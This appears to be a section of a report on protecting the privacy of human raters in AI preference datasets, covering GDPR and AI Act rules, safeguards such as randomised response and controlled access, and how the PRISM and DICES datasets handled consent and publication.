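Europe's main privacy law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and Britain has its own version. The GDPR covers personal data, which means information about identifiable people. Pseudonymised data generally count if someone could use additional information to link an identifier to a person, but truly anonymous data don't. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the methods people are reasonably likely to use, considering factors such as cost and available technology. A dataset that seemed anonymous in 2023 may therefore no longer be anonymous now that a language model can search the web for the people in it.

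A GDPR recital, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, encourages pseudonymisation and says that organisations should keep the information needed to identify people separate from the pseudonymised data. For a rater pool, that means storing the list linking platform accounts to identifiers away from the labels.

Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the use of data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs" unless an exception applies. It also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The word "revealing" makes the rule broad. A builder who doesn't ask about religion but asks raters to describe their core beliefs will probably still collect religious and philosophical beliefs.

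One exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. Another covers research and statistics, according to a summary in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The builder must be able to prove that each rater gave it, and raters must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

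The consent form should mention both publication and training, because "I agree that my data may support research" hardly covers a public file that any company can use to train a commercial chatbot. Another reason to offer "Prefer not to say" is that a rater who would lose their pay by refusing to state their religion is not choosing very freely.

The EU's AI Act has a separate allowance for sensitive data. It originally let only the providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the allowance to deployers of high-risk systems and to people who provide or deploy other AI systems and models. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The user of the data must meet several conditions:

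- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task.
- The user pseudonymises the sensitive data, limits its reuse and controls who can see it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The user deletes it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The user's records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary.

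For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's examples are tools that assess applications for permits and licences. It's less clear whether a chatbot would qualify if its tone suits one religious group better than another.

Where the allowance applies, a developer could privately check whether its reward model predicts Muslim raters' choices less accurately than other people's. It couldn't keep the raters' religions to personalise a chatbot, or publish them, since no other party may see them. To do either, it would need explicit consent or another exception under the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a separate proposal to add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. Even if the proposal becomes law, the exception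 may not fit a survey that deliberately asks for such data.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers all the ways of identifying a rater.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Answers that the builder never stores | The same facts in free text or conversations |
| Coarser categories | Raters with unusual combinations of attributes | Free text and conversations |
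| Separate files without a shared identifier | The rest of a rater's data after someone finds one part | Each part on its own |
| Controlled access | All the data, from people without approval | Leaks and misuse by approved users |
| Terms against re-identification | Raters, from users who respect the terms | Raters, from everyone else |
| Random noise | Individual answers | Anything the builder publishes without noise |
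| Withdrawal | Future copies of the data | Existing downloads and trained models |

Publishing demographics and conversations in separate files protects raters only if nobody can join the files, and anyone can join them when both contain the same identifier. Removing that identifier defeats the dataset's main purpose, because analysts can no longer relate a profile to a label. Separate files therefore work best for data that researchers rarely need to link to the rest, such as written feedback on the survey itself.

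Noise has a similar problem. In a method called randomised response, each rater secretly tosses a coin before a yes-or-no question. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and let the second coin decide. Nobody can be sure what a "yes" means, but an analyst can still estimate the true share:

true share = 2 × (observed share − 0.25)

Suppose 30 of 1,500 raters belong to a religious minority. About 23 of them and 368 of the others would answer yes. The analyst's estimate of the minority's share would average the correct 2 per cent, but with a margin of error of more than 4 points. Only about one in 17 raters recorded as members would actually belong to the minority, so a reward model conditioned on these answers would learn almost nothing about the group. Noise is far more useful for published totals, where changing the count of 30 by two or three people gives members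 some protection and hardly affects conclusions.

A builder can also have a language model rewrite free text to remove identifying details. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tests this approach on the 53 transcripts. It measures whether a model with web search can still identify the interviewee, and whether the rewritten text keeps the information researchers need about the person's background and behaviour. Both tests would suit rater profiles. But rewriting could remove the baker's reference to the village, which may be the most informative part of the description, and heavy rewriting would replace the rater's wording with the model's.

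Controlled access preserves the most detail. The builder can publish the labels with coarse attributes and give the full profiles only to researchers who sign an agreement. A stricter version keeps the profiles on the builder's computers, where approved researchers run their analyses and take away only the results. Controlled access costs money for as long as people want to use the data, and the builder must decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. It is simpler to withhold sensitive parts altogether, as OpenAI did with the self-descriptions in Collective Alignment 1.

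### What PRISM and DICES did

PRISM is unusually open. Its survey and conversation files share an identifier, and they include raters' own words for their ethnicity and religion. Kirk and colleagues ran a program over all the text to find phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 of the 38,183 texts written by raters, and the researchers read all 167 and found no personal information. This is reassuring about contact details, but neither check would have caught a description that identifies a rater without them.

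The consent form told raters that the researchers would publish their data under a numeric identifier. It warned that demographic information and short survey answers could identify them, but the warning didn't mention the conversations. Raters had 14 days to withdraw their data. This deadline would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR if consent were the legal basis, because people can withdraw consent at any time, but universities often rely on a different basis. Raters can still ask for removal after publication. The researchers promise to verify the person's identity and delete the entries within 30 days, but this doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

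PRISM's terms forbid users from re-identifying anyone, including by combining the data with other sources. This gives honest researchers a clear rule, but the files are free to download, so Kirk and colleagues would have little chance of noticing a violation. They acknowledge that the risk of re-identification remains.

DICES appears to have published fewer sensitive attributes than it collected. Its survey covered gender, transgender identity, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, native language and disability, and raters could decline any question. The consent form had a separate place to agree to the use of sensitive information. Aroyo and colleagues list gender, ethnic group and age group among the published data, but not sexual orientation, transgender identity or disability.

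DICES raters also left almost no text to search for, because they judged other people's conversations instead of writing their own. This is a considerable advantage of shared items. But DICES-350 had only 123 raters, and two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups make 30 combinations. That is about four people per combination, so some raters are probably the only person in theirs. The data also include the time of each response, which a colleague or contractor might be able to match to a rater using work records.

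The paperwork for DICES protected raters less than the data itself did. The consent form let Google share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", and the licence printed with the paper has no clause against re-identification. The survey told raters that their answers would "only be shared in the aggregate" with Google and possibly in a publication or data release. Some raters may have thought this meant only totals would become public, but the files have a row for each rater and conversation. Raters could email Google to ask it to delete their personal data, but Google reserved the right to keep anything that didn't identify them.

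### Documenting the pool without exposing it

A builder who can't publish individual profiles can still describe the rater pool as a whole. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Croissant-RAI, a set of standard fields that search engines and machine-learning software can read. The paper's example of the rater demographics field, "rai:annotatorDemographics", gives the number of DICES-350 raters in each gender, generation and ethnic group. Another field records which sensitive attributes the dataset contains, and a third gives the number of labels per item.

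The demographics field holds free text, so a program can find it but can't reliably compare two builders' entries. One might give percentages and another might write "a diverse pool". A builder can make the field more useful by listing the exact categories and counts, how many people declined each question, and the recruitment date.

Totals carry much less risk than individual rows, but they can still reveal details about a rater. Earlier in this report, subtracting the final DICES counts from the original ones showed which groups the 19 removed raters came from. If only one rater had left between versions, the same subtraction would have revealed that person's gender, ethnicity and age group. A builder can avoid this by rounding the counts or by waiting until several raters have left before updating them.

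### Useful detail and identifying detail

Describing raters in detail makes it harder to protect their privacy. A yes-or-no question that splits the pool evenly halves the number of people who could match a given profile, and eleven such questions are enough to single out one rater among 1,500. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way identifies hardly anyone, but it also doesn't help explain why raters' preferences differ.

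Some answers are less risky to publish than others, because an attacker can use an answer to identify a rater only if they know it from another source. Neighbours and colleagues often know a rater's age, country, religion and education, but few know whether the rater likes short answers or wants a chatbot to express opinions. Stated preferences about AI behaviour are therefore safer to publish than demographics, at least when recorded as fixed options or sliders, and they are closer to what a reward model has to predict.
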